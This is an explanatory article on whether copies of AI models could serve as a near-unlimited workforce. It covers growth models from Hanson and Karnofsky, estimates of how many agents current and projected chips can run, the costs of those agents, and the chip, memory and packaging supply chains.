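# Whether copies of AI systems can serve as a near-unlimited workforce

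## The idea of a workforce that can be copied

A country's supply of labour, the work people do to produce goods and services, depends on how many adults live there, how long they work and what they know how to do. Since the early 2020s, AI systems have taken over some of this work, including programming, customer service and drafting documents. These systems are software, so whoever owns one can run as many copies as they can buy or rent computer chips for. If each copy did roughly what an employee does, the supply of labour would no longer depend only on births and schooling, and could grow as fast as factories make chips. Some researchers expect the world economy to grow about ten times faster than it does now as a result. Others expect the copies to be held back by tasks they cannot do, or by shortages that extra labour cannot relieve.

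### Why labour is the slow input

Economists classify most inputs to production as labour or capital. Capital includes machines, buildings, vehicles and other equipment. It is accumulable, meaning that people can increase the stock of it by investing output. A furniture maker can buy a second saw with last year's earnings, use it to make more furniture, and put part of the proceeds towards a third. Labour mostly can't be accumulated in this way. Schools make workers more productive, and a rich country can attract migrants, but no firm can turn its profits into additional adults, and migration doesn't increase the number of adults in the world.

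A production function puts this in symbols. It is a formula that gives the output of an economy for any combination of inputs, and the most common version, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, is

Y = A·K^(1−α)·L^α

Y is output, the total value of goods and services the economy produces in a year. K is the stock of capital and L is the amount of labour. A is total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy gets out of its capital and labour and reflects technology, know-how and organisation. The exponent α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. If L rises by 1%, Y rises by about α%. In competitive markets, α is also the share of national income that goes to workers. A conventional value is 0.7.

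At that value, doubling both inputs doubles output. With the same workforce, doubling output takes about ten times as much capital (10^0.3 is almost exactly 2), and doubling it again takes another tenfold increase. Each additional machine per worker adds less than the one before, so long-run growth has to come from L or A. If people could buy L the way they buy K, this limit on growth from investment would disappear, which is why growth theorists took an interest in copyable workers well before anybody could build one.

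Human labor (L) is growing slowly. *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm, 2026), a World Bank study, counts 5,331 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2025 and projects 755 million more by 2050, an increase of 14%, or about 0.5% a year. The growth is also very uneven, with a projected gain of 625 million in Sub-Saharan Africa and losses of 60 million in the advanced economies and 206 million in East Asia and the Pacific. *The Global Labor Market and the End of World Population Growth* (Leibbrandt and Lam, 2025) projects that the world's working-age population will peak at 6.3 billion in 2070. Demographers have been moving such dates earlier. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the total world population will peak within this century, compared with about 30% in the projections of a decade earlier.

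Much of each new generation replaces an older one. About 1.2 billion young people in developing economies will reach working age by 2035, probably the largest such cohort the world will ever see, but Chrimes and colleagues expect the working-age population of those countries to grow by only 447 million. Nearly two thirds of the newcomers will replace people who grow too old or die. On a rough extrapolation of recent trends, only just over 400 million of the 1.2 billion would have jobs in 2035, and some 300 million would be neither working nor studying.

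Raising and training a human worker also takes a long time. A child born in December 2026 enters the working-age statistics in 2041, finishes a first degree in the late 2040s and, if she chooses medicine, may be past thirty before she practises as a specialist. Everyone who will be twenty in 2040 is already alive, so a government that wanted more engineers in that year could train a larger share of those people or recruit from abroad, but it could not add to their number.

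### What it means to copy a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the program and adjusts the parameters a little at each step, so that the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The computing capacity used is called compute. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in the equivalent number of a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The parameters stay fixed after training, and all of the model's abilities, such as using French, answering tax law questions or debugging code, depend on them.

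Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The model processes and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and every token uses some compute. A model with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account can carry out whole tasks over many steps. An agent is one continuously running session of this kind.

Copying an AI model means copying the file that holds its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. A data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 80 seconds. The copy starts with every skill of the original because those skills are contained in the parameters. Human skills cannot be copied this way. Teaching someone even part of a surgeon's skill takes years of lectures and supervised practice, and each new trainee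 has to go through the same process.

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, and the expense is in the chips that run it. One loaded copy can also serve many agents at once, because the chips process their sessions in parallel. The number of agents at work therefore depends on how much compute is available for inference, and very little on the number of files.

One qualification matters for any comparison with employees. A copy has the skills that the model had when training ended. What an agent picks up on the job, such as the layout of a client's software or the preferences of a particular manager, sits in the text of its own session and leaves the parameters untouched. Other agents have it only if somebody passes the notes on. (The owner can duplicate a session halfway through, notes included, so even this kind of experience copies more easily than a person's.)

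Set beside a human worker, a copy is odd in several ways:

- Hours. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An agent can run for all of them, which by itself makes a factor of about four.
- Speed. Chips can produce text faster than anyone types it, and more chips or better ones can raise the pace. An agent waiting for a laboratory result or a customer's reply waits as long as a person would.
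- Training cost. The developer pays for training once, however many agents then use the model. If training cost a billion dollars and a million agents ran on the result, that would be $1,000 each. Schooling costs about as much for the millionth pupil as for the first.
- Pausing. An owner can stop an agent in the middle of a task, store the session, and resume it a month later with nothing forgotten. A firm could run ten thousand agents for one afternoon and none the next day, with no recruitment beforehand and no redundancy pay afterwards.
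- Weaknesses. Copies share their blind spots. Some chance enters into how a model picks its words, so two copies seldom give identical answers, but they lean towards the same mistakes.

It is easy to underrate the risk of copies sharing the same faults. When one accountant in a large firm misreads a tax rule, a colleague may well notice, because the colleague studied elsewhere and has made different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may all misread it, so asking another copy to check the work is a weaker safeguard than asking another person. Shared faults also weaken security, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. On the other hand, a developer who corrects a fault in training corrects it for every copy that runs the new version, which no professional body can do for its members.

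### Hanson, the Duplicator and the country of geniuses

Economists have known since David Ricardo wrote on machinery in 1821 that machines able to take a worker's place outright could have drastic effects on wages and population. For most of the time since then the point stayed theoretical, because actual machines mostly made workers more valuable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built it into a standard growth model. He split the L of the production function in two:

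L = H + U

In Hanson's model, H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to substitute for it, which might be AI programs or "uploads", simulations of particular human brains. H grows at a fixed rate set by population. Investors buy U out of the economy's output, as they buy factories, for as long as a machine worker earns enough to repay its cost. The population of machine workers can therefore grow as quickly as demand for labour requires. With parameter values that Hanson considered conservative, the growth of the world economy rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. He acknowledges that this result depends on the free growth of U and on the assumption that computers improve faster than technology in general.

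Hanson announced a first version of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* at the end of September 1998. By the next day he was answering a reader, Joe Jenkins, who was grappling with the idea that the machine population could grow at will. Jenkins asked whether intelligent beings would object once they saw thousands of copies of themselves, but he weakened his own objection by adding that one willing candidate would be enough. An employer who can copy workers needs to find only one who will take an unpleasant job, even if the work requires a million.

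Twenty years later, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the argument without involving AI in *The Duplicator* (2021). He borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that one person walks into and two identical people walk out of. The copy starts as an adult with the original's memories and skills. The machine can make any number of copies, though each one costs something to make.

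Karnofsky begins with economic history. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more children, who grew up to have more ideas. Growth models that include this whole loop predict that growth speeds up over time, and Karnofsky thinks they fit the past 5,000 years reasonably well. Over the last few hundred years, however, growth has been roughly steady. He favours the explanation that people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change called the demographic transition, so more output stopped leading to more people. The Duplicator would restore the loop by turning output into people again, without the twenty-year wait for children to grow up.

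Karnofsky's worked example shows how growth accelerates. Suppose 100 people make 100 units of goods, each duplicate takes ten units to make, and the ideas of those 100 people raise productivity by 5%. A year later, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units, which is enough for 11 or 12 more duplicates. The population grew by 10% in the first year and grows by 10.5% in the second. The growth rate keeps rising because each person produces a larger share of the goods needed to make the next duplicate. Eventually the figures become too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet to display. A version in which the population grows at a constant rate runs for about a thousand years without reaching that limit.

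Karnofsky names two weak points in this argument. Ideas may get harder to find, in which case the loop accelerates only if the population of thinkers grows faster than the difficulty does, and whether past growth followed the accelerating pattern is still disputed. The difference between copying a person and copying a model seems more serious here. The Duplicator copies a whole person, with hands, the capacity to learn any trade and the standing to sign a contract, while copying a model yields only what the model can already do. The loop is complete if models can do everything people do for pay. If they can do only part of it, however large, people still have to supply the rest, and their number grows at 0.5% a year.

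Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes a future model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. Once training ends, the developer could use the same chips to run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or together, as colleagues would.

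Amodei runs a company that sells such models, which is a reason to read his capability forecast with some care. But his essay is less extravagant than the slogan. He rejects the idea that the copies would transform the world within days, and lists what would slow them down: experiments on living cells can only go so fast, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He compares this to an air force short of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. He expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits eventually, and says the key question is how fast.

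In a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million of these geniuses appearing in about 2027. The figure comes from a thought experiment about national security, not an estimate of how many copies chips could run, but it gives a sense of scale. The world's working-age population grows by about 30 million a year, so 50 million is about twenty months of growth. If each copy also worked ten times as fast as a person, and all of that speed turned into finished work, the copies would do the work of 500 million people, or more than sixteen years of growth.

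Most of the difficulty lies in that last "if", and addressing it requires a stricter unit than the copy or the agent. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time person, counting only tasks that AI can perform. The effective workforce is the number of human workers plus the number of human-equivalent AI workers, which is Hanson's H + U with a measurable U. How large could U be with existing chips? How fast can it grow, given what it takes to make and power more chips? How much of people's work can agents do, alone or in the thousands, at a desk or through robots? If an economy had such workers, how much more would it produce, and what would happen to human workers' wages and jobs?

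## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

Published estimates of how many AI workers could be run range from about a hundred thousand to eight billion. Some count one company's chips in 2025, while others count all the chips that factories will ship by the end of 2027. But much of the spread comes from converting a chip's output into a number of workers, for which researchers have no agreed method. The output itself is better understood, because companies that sell access to models need to know how many customers each machine can serve.

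### What one more agent needs

An AI chip has fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that must hold the model's parameters while the model runs. Agents on the same chips share one copy of the parameters, but each has its own context, the text of its session so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened, its search results and its earlier output. The chips store intermediate results from each context in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Each additional agent therefore takes up some memory and some computing time.

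*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each rack joins 72 chips into effectively one large machine. The GB200 version has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the model's parameters, at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes of it. The cache for a context of 8,000 tokens takes up another 280 megabytes. At that rate, a context of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, needs 4.5 gigabytes, less than 1% of the space the parameters take.

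Serving a request has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process the input and fill the cache. They process all the input tokens in parallel, so they do a lot of arithmetic for each parameter they fetch from memory, and arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Epoch estimates that 8,000 input tokens take one millisecond of the rack's time. During decode, the chips produce the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it, and they must fetch the parameters again for every token. Fetching 500 gigabytes of parameters at the rack's 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 868 milliseconds. Fetching the session's own cache adds only half a millisecond over the whole reply.

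Those 868 milliseconds are the same whether one person is waiting or five hundred, since the chips can apply each parameter to every session while they have it to hand. Engineers call the sessions that a rack handles together a batch. For a batch of B sessions, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the time in milliseconds is roughly

t = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B)

Here 1.5·B is the arithmetic for prefill and decode, and 869 + 0.5·B is the movement of data. The larger of the two sets the time a batch takes, because a rack can start on the next batch's input while the current batch waits for memory. A single session takes 0.87 seconds and a batch of 869 takes 1.3 seconds, so the rack does 869 times as much work in 1.5 times as long. Beyond that size, arithmetic is the limit, so total output stays at about 670,000 tokens a second and each new session slows the others.

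Real racks fall short of this. Epoch refined its formulas to include, among other things, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. It then compared the formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related model. The formulas fit best with the chips at 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated speed at moving data, which lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second.

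By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, together about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch estimates that these racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion from inputs of 25,000, and 500 million from inputs of 128,000. An input sixteen times as long cuts output by a factor of forty because the chips must process more text for each reply and relate every token to all the earlier ones. Epoch takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users will tolerate. At that speed the racks could run about 570 million sessions at once with 8,000-token inputs, or 14 million with 128,000-token inputs.

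The long-context figure is too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch treats each request as new, whereas an agent returns to the same growing text each turn. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a test built on agent sessions with contexts that can exceed a million tokens. In this test, more than 95% of the input comes from the cache, so the chips don't have to process it again. They must still store it and read it back for every token they produce, so memory matters even more for agents than for chatbots.

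Direct measurements of agents per chip have existed only since June 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark for them. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes how the company replays recorded sessions in which agents fix bugs in public software, with up to 200 turns each and an average input of about 27,000 tokens. The testers double the number of simultaneous agents until replies come too slowly, then search for the largest number the hardware can sustain. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip for a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a comparatively cheap Chinese model, and 1.4 per chip for the older H200. Both results are for the slowest service tier, which Nvidia gives as 30 tokens a second and Artificial Analysis as 20. A fair comparison would probably show a smaller gap, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set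 up the H200 system and warns that its set-up may have more room for improvement.

Small installations do much worse than racks because a large model's parameters take up most of their memory. The benchmarking project aistack, run by the research institute imec, tested Kimi K3, whose parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Its *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) reports that a server with eight B300 chips and 2.3 terabytes of HBM could serve 16 coding sessions at once, or two per chip. An eight-chip B200 server has 1.5 terabytes, which is enough for the parameters but leaves almost no room for context. On a GB300 rack, with 20.7 terabytes, the same parameters would fill only 7% of the memory.

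The number of agents also depends on how fast each one has to run. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) compares results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest rack, that the industry body MLCommons published in November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, each received about 32 tokens a second. With five at once, each received 161, but the rack produced about a sixtieth as much in total. The rack might have been able to handle more than five requests at the higher speed, so the results don't give the exact tradeoff between speed and number of agents, but they show why a figure for agents per chip means little without a stated speed.

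### Dividing compute by the speed of a brain

The simplest way to estimate how many AI workers a stock of chips can run is to divide the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute, commonly 10^15 operations a second. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so by this method one chip equals about one brain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents, which would equal 20 million brains at peak speed, though chips run well below their peak when serving a model.

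Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, apply the method to one company, mainly to contrast it with their own. They estimate that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in the autumn of 2025, which was 44% of its total. Assuming that the chips reached between 5% and 30% of their peak speed, they arrive at about 10^25 operations a day. A brain working at 10^15 operations a second does 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so the division is

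10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000

Denain and colleagues round 116,000 workers to 100,000 and call this about 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million. That ratio can't be right, because 7 million is only 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 or 60 million. The post's subtitle mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft.

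Even a ratio of 60 overstates the difference, because the division above counts 24 hours of brain activity a day, while the 7 million workers each work eight hours a day. Eight hours of brain activity is 2.88 × 10^19 operations, which gives 347,000 workers and a ratio of 20.

The method has a more serious problem than an error in a ratio, because it relies on the number of operations a brain performs. Denain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows this number precisely, and a model doesn't need to perform as many operations as a brain to produce the same text. They estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. Human thought, counted in words, runs at about eight tokens a second. To match that, GPT-5 would need between one and five trillion operations a second, some 200 to 1,200 times fewer than the estimate for the brain.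 A brain-based count is a reasonable guess for a future AI that needs as much computation as a person does, but it is of little use for the models that companies run now.

### Dividing tokens by a day's work

Denain and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio of the tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day to the tokens a human worker gets through.

The estimate of daily token production combines two methods. The first divides 10^25 operations a day by the operations needed per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second starts from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and business customers who connect their own software to the model add perhaps a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing around 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, so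 an estimate of this size is at least plausible.

The number of tokens a worker uses each day is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could deploy 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may accomplish less than a token of human thought. For a more direct comparison, Denain and colleagues use data from METR, a research group that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long people take to do them. On these tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day would support between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

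Their final estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR-based range and far below 80 million. That seems right, because tokens spent on finished tasks are better evidence than the speed of inner speech. However, the number of tokens needed to match a given amount of human work varies with the task. For example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than the thinking-speed figure suggests.

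Seven million human-equivalent workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but less than 1% of the world's workforce. The figure counts only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have filled 7 million jobs.

Newer token totals can distort this calculation because companies usually report input and output together. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products in 2026, but only about 130 million of those were output, assuming, as Epoch AI does, eight input tokens for each output token. Agents make the problem worse because most of what they process is text they have processed before. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models,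 but the agents did not necessarily do five times as much work.

Meta's token use provides a rough test of the rate for converting tokens into digital workers. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At the METR-based rate, that equals between 0.125 and 1.25 digital workers per employee. If the upper figure were right, Meta would have more than doubled its effective workforce, which seems unlikely. Some of those tokens must have gone into work that produced nothing useful or that nobody would have paid a person to do.

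### Multiplying chips by agents

The remaining method estimates how many agents fit on the chips without counting tokens. Early versions considered how many copies of a model could run on the chips that had trained it. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this approach and quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, background to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, at 50 times human thinking speed and on 6% of the company's compute. In thinking speed alone, that would equal 50 million people who never slept. Both estimates predate any published benchmark of agents per chip, and the forecast also relied on guesses about what future models would need, so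 they are now mainly of historical interest.

The current estimate comes from a study by Jason Li of Epoch AI, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a shorter account. Li starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2025 to 2027, because HBM supply limits how many AI chips factories can finish. He calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could make with that memory, then multiplies the total by the number of agents one such chip can run. The agents in his study run on models such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

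The number of AI workers a stock of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives a range of about 30 to 170 million simultaneous agents for frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. The same chips would run 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents.

If the study used about 57.5 agents per chip, the figure Nvidia reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then 1.9 billion agents correspond to about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the frontier range would be one to five agents per chip. Developers don't publish the size of their frontier models, so outsiders have to infer how many agents fit on a chip, which is one reason the range is so wide.

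The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's thought experiment fall within the estimated range. But Li's agents are sessions of models that customers could use in 2026, and nobody knows how much hardware the kind of model Amodei describes would need. The estimate also includes all the chips that factories could ship by the end of 2027, and Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could keep some of them out of use after that date.

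### From agents to full-time workers

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each. At that rate, 30 to 170 million frontier agents supply the hours of 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper model supply the hours of 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The conversion assumes that all the chips serve agents all the time. Developers need many of them for training and experiments, and OpenAI's 44% for inference in 2025 also had to cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of compute serves paying customers. Applying those shares to the frontier range gives:

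| Share of chips running agents | Frontier agents at once | Full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30–170 million | 140–720 million |
| 44% | 13–75 million | 62–317 million |
| 20% | 6–34 million | 28–144 million |

The hours an agent is running also include time spent waiting, which shouldn't be counted as work. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, the typical simulated wait for a tool is one second, which is reasonable for an agent that edits code and runs short checks. An agent that needs a long simulation to finish, or a manager's approval, may do nothing for most of the day. Its chips can serve other sessions in the meantime, so little compute is wasted.

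Speed has the opposite effect, because at 35 tokens a second an agent produces text about four times as fast as Denain and colleagues' figure for human thought. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's compute could run only 6.8 million digital employees. It argues that they could still match the output of 68 to 680 million people in code and documents, because agents write those 10 to 100 times faster. No single speed factor fits all kinds of work, however. The advantage disappears in ordinary desktop software, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task and each step can be slow.

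The 4.2 can be checked against the token figures. An agent writing without a break at 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens in a day, which is three eight-hour shifts by the clock. At the METR-based rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per shift, that output equals between 0.4 and 3.8 shifts, and at the thinking-speed rate it equals more than 12. Counting by hours therefore gives an estimate towards the high end of the range from actual tasks, at least for a model that uses as many tokens as GPT-5 did. Newer models may need fewer tokens, or may use more of them on harder problems. All of these conversions assume that the agent finishes the task to an acceptable standard.

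### The assumptions that matter most

The choice of model affects Li's estimate more than any other factor. Switching from a frontier model to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of agents by at least 11, and by around 60 (from 30 million to 1.9 billion) if the starting point is the low estimate for Claude Fable 5. But the 1.9 billion agents can do a smaller set of tasks than the 30 million, so an employer who needs the harder tasks done can't make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it.

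The number of tokens in a day's work comes next, with a factor of 33 between the thinking-speed figure and the top of the METR-based range. Researchers could measure this number by recording the tokens that agents use on finished tasks in accounting, law or administration, as METR's tests allow for software. That would considerably narrow the interval around Denain and colleagues' estimate of 7 million.

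Context length and speed per agent can each change the number of agents tenfold or more, but the operator partly controls both. A firm that wants many agents can run them slowly with short contexts, while one that wants a quick answer to a hard question can give a whole rack to a few sessions. The share of chips set aside for inference matters less, since raising it from 20% to 100% increases the number fivefold. The length of the human working week hardly matters by comparison.

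Measuring chips by operations per second, the usual method, leaves some room for error because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes an index that includes both. The choice of measure makes a practical difference. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times while its compute grew only 2.6 times.

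### What the agents would cost and earn

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do work that would take a programmer an hour for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer. The estimate is based on 100,000 to a million tokens per task at $10 per million output tokens, and it covers only tasks that the model completes.

The revenue estimate in Li and Bye gives a rough price for an hour of an agent's running time. They assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers at current API prices, the per-token rates that developers charge other firms for access to a model. The frontier estimate then implies revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of 30 to 170 million agents, running all 8,760 hours of the year, would supply 53 to 298 billion agent-hours. The average price is therefore between $9 and $100 an hour, where the low end divides the lower revenue by the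 larger number of agent-hours and the high end does the reverse.

Running a frontier agent for the 2,080 hours of a full-time working year costs $18,000 to $210,000, roughly the range of salaries in rich countries. The agent is therefore a bargain only where it gets through much more in an hour than a person does, or where the employer can stop paying as soon as the task is done.

The revenue figure of $2.6 trillion is about 25 times the combined annualised revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Stewart puts at $65 billion and $40 billion. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That is still less than half of the lower figure, so at current prices the industry is building more capacity than its sales trend can fill.

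Prices are unlikely to stay at current levels. David Roodman and Luke Emberson, also at Epoch AI, find that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year, as Stewart reports. Duane McMullen, a reader of the estimate, objected that "current API prices" was a big assumption for this reason. Customers may move up to better, more expensive models as the old ones get cheaper, which would hold average prices up. If they don't, developers would have to sell 13 times as much work after a year to earn the same amount. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow that fast or the industry will end up with a glut of agents.

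## How fast the number can grow, and what chips, memory and power allow

More chips and thriftier models raise the number of AI workers, and longer tasks lower it. From one year to the next, the growth factors combine like this:

workers = serving capacity × model efficiency ÷ tokens per task

Serving capacity is the number of tokens per second that all the world's AI chips could produce from one fixed model. Suppose that in a year this capacity triples, new models need a quarter as much computing per token, and agents use twice as many tokens per task. The number of workers then grows by a factor of 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6.

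### Growth in serving capacity

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. The working-age population would take about 140 years to double if it grew 0.5% a year, and demographers expect it to peak long before then.

Growth has slowed since the start of the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, according to Stewart. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The stock of chips is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate drifts towards that of sales, and 3.3 times a year probably overstates the current pace. Li's finding that compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year is consistent with this. The data show weak signs of a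 further slowdown, which could be a lull between two generations of chips.

Li found that the capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, doubling every five and a half months. The difference comes from memory, which has improved faster than arithmetic in newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips can fetch data) shipped with AI chips grows 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. This advantage can't last indefinitely, because arithmetic sets the limit once memory is fast enough. Epoch AI projected that if compute grows 3.4 times a year and bandwidth 4.1 times, serving capacity will grow close to 3.4 times a year for both short and long sessions.

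Sales figures also exceed the number of chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The sales figures are also estimates, and in most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

### Falling prices, and how to avoid counting them twice

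The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, which Stewart reports is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Other estimates differ a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI has published a range of 9 to 900, depending on the level of performance.

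Multiplying the 13-fold yearly fall in price by the 4.6-fold rise in serving capacity, to get 60-fold yearly growth in the number of AI workers, counts some of the same gain twice. When a new rack produces more tokens per dollar, serving capacity rises and the price of a token falls. Prices also fall when sellers compete and accept thinner margins, which makes agents cheaper to hire but doesn't create capacity to run more of them.

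The calculation should therefore use only the gain from models and software. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates this gain at 3 to 10 times a year, after trying to exclude the effects of hardware and competition. Multiplying it by 4.6 gives growth of 14 to 46 times a year in the number of agents that can do a fixed set of tasks. The range is wide because these effects are hard to separate, and the essay describes its estimate as significantly uncertain.

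The price of reaching a benchmark score already includes all the tokens the model used. Dividing an efficiency gain based on such prices by growth in tokens per task therefore counts that growth twice, unless the tasks themselves have changed.

In practice, employers move agents on to longer and harder jobs as soon as the models can manage them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, opens up new tasks largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now make up most of the traffic that commercial models serve. Epoch AI calculates that a rack running Kimi K2.6 stops gaining from added sessions at 869 sessions when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but at about 130 when they are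 25,000 tokens long.

How fast the number of agents can grow depends on the work. For work that models can already do, such as fixing a routine software bug, the number of agents the chips could run may well be growing more than tenfold a year. For work at the edge of the best models' abilities, larger models and longer sessions offset much of the efficiency gain, so growth in serving capacity is a better guide to how fast the number of agents can grow.

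### Wafers, packaging and memory

Most AI chips begin at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. Its factories, called fabs, print circuits onto silicon wafers and cut the wafers into dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. TSMC then mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The dies leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and are packaged about eight weeks before it ships.

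Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The shares differ because phone and laptop processors also need advanced logic, but use ordinary memory and simpler packaging. Hardly anyone outside AI needed high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS packaging in large quantities, so the industry had built little capacity for either when demand rose sharply.

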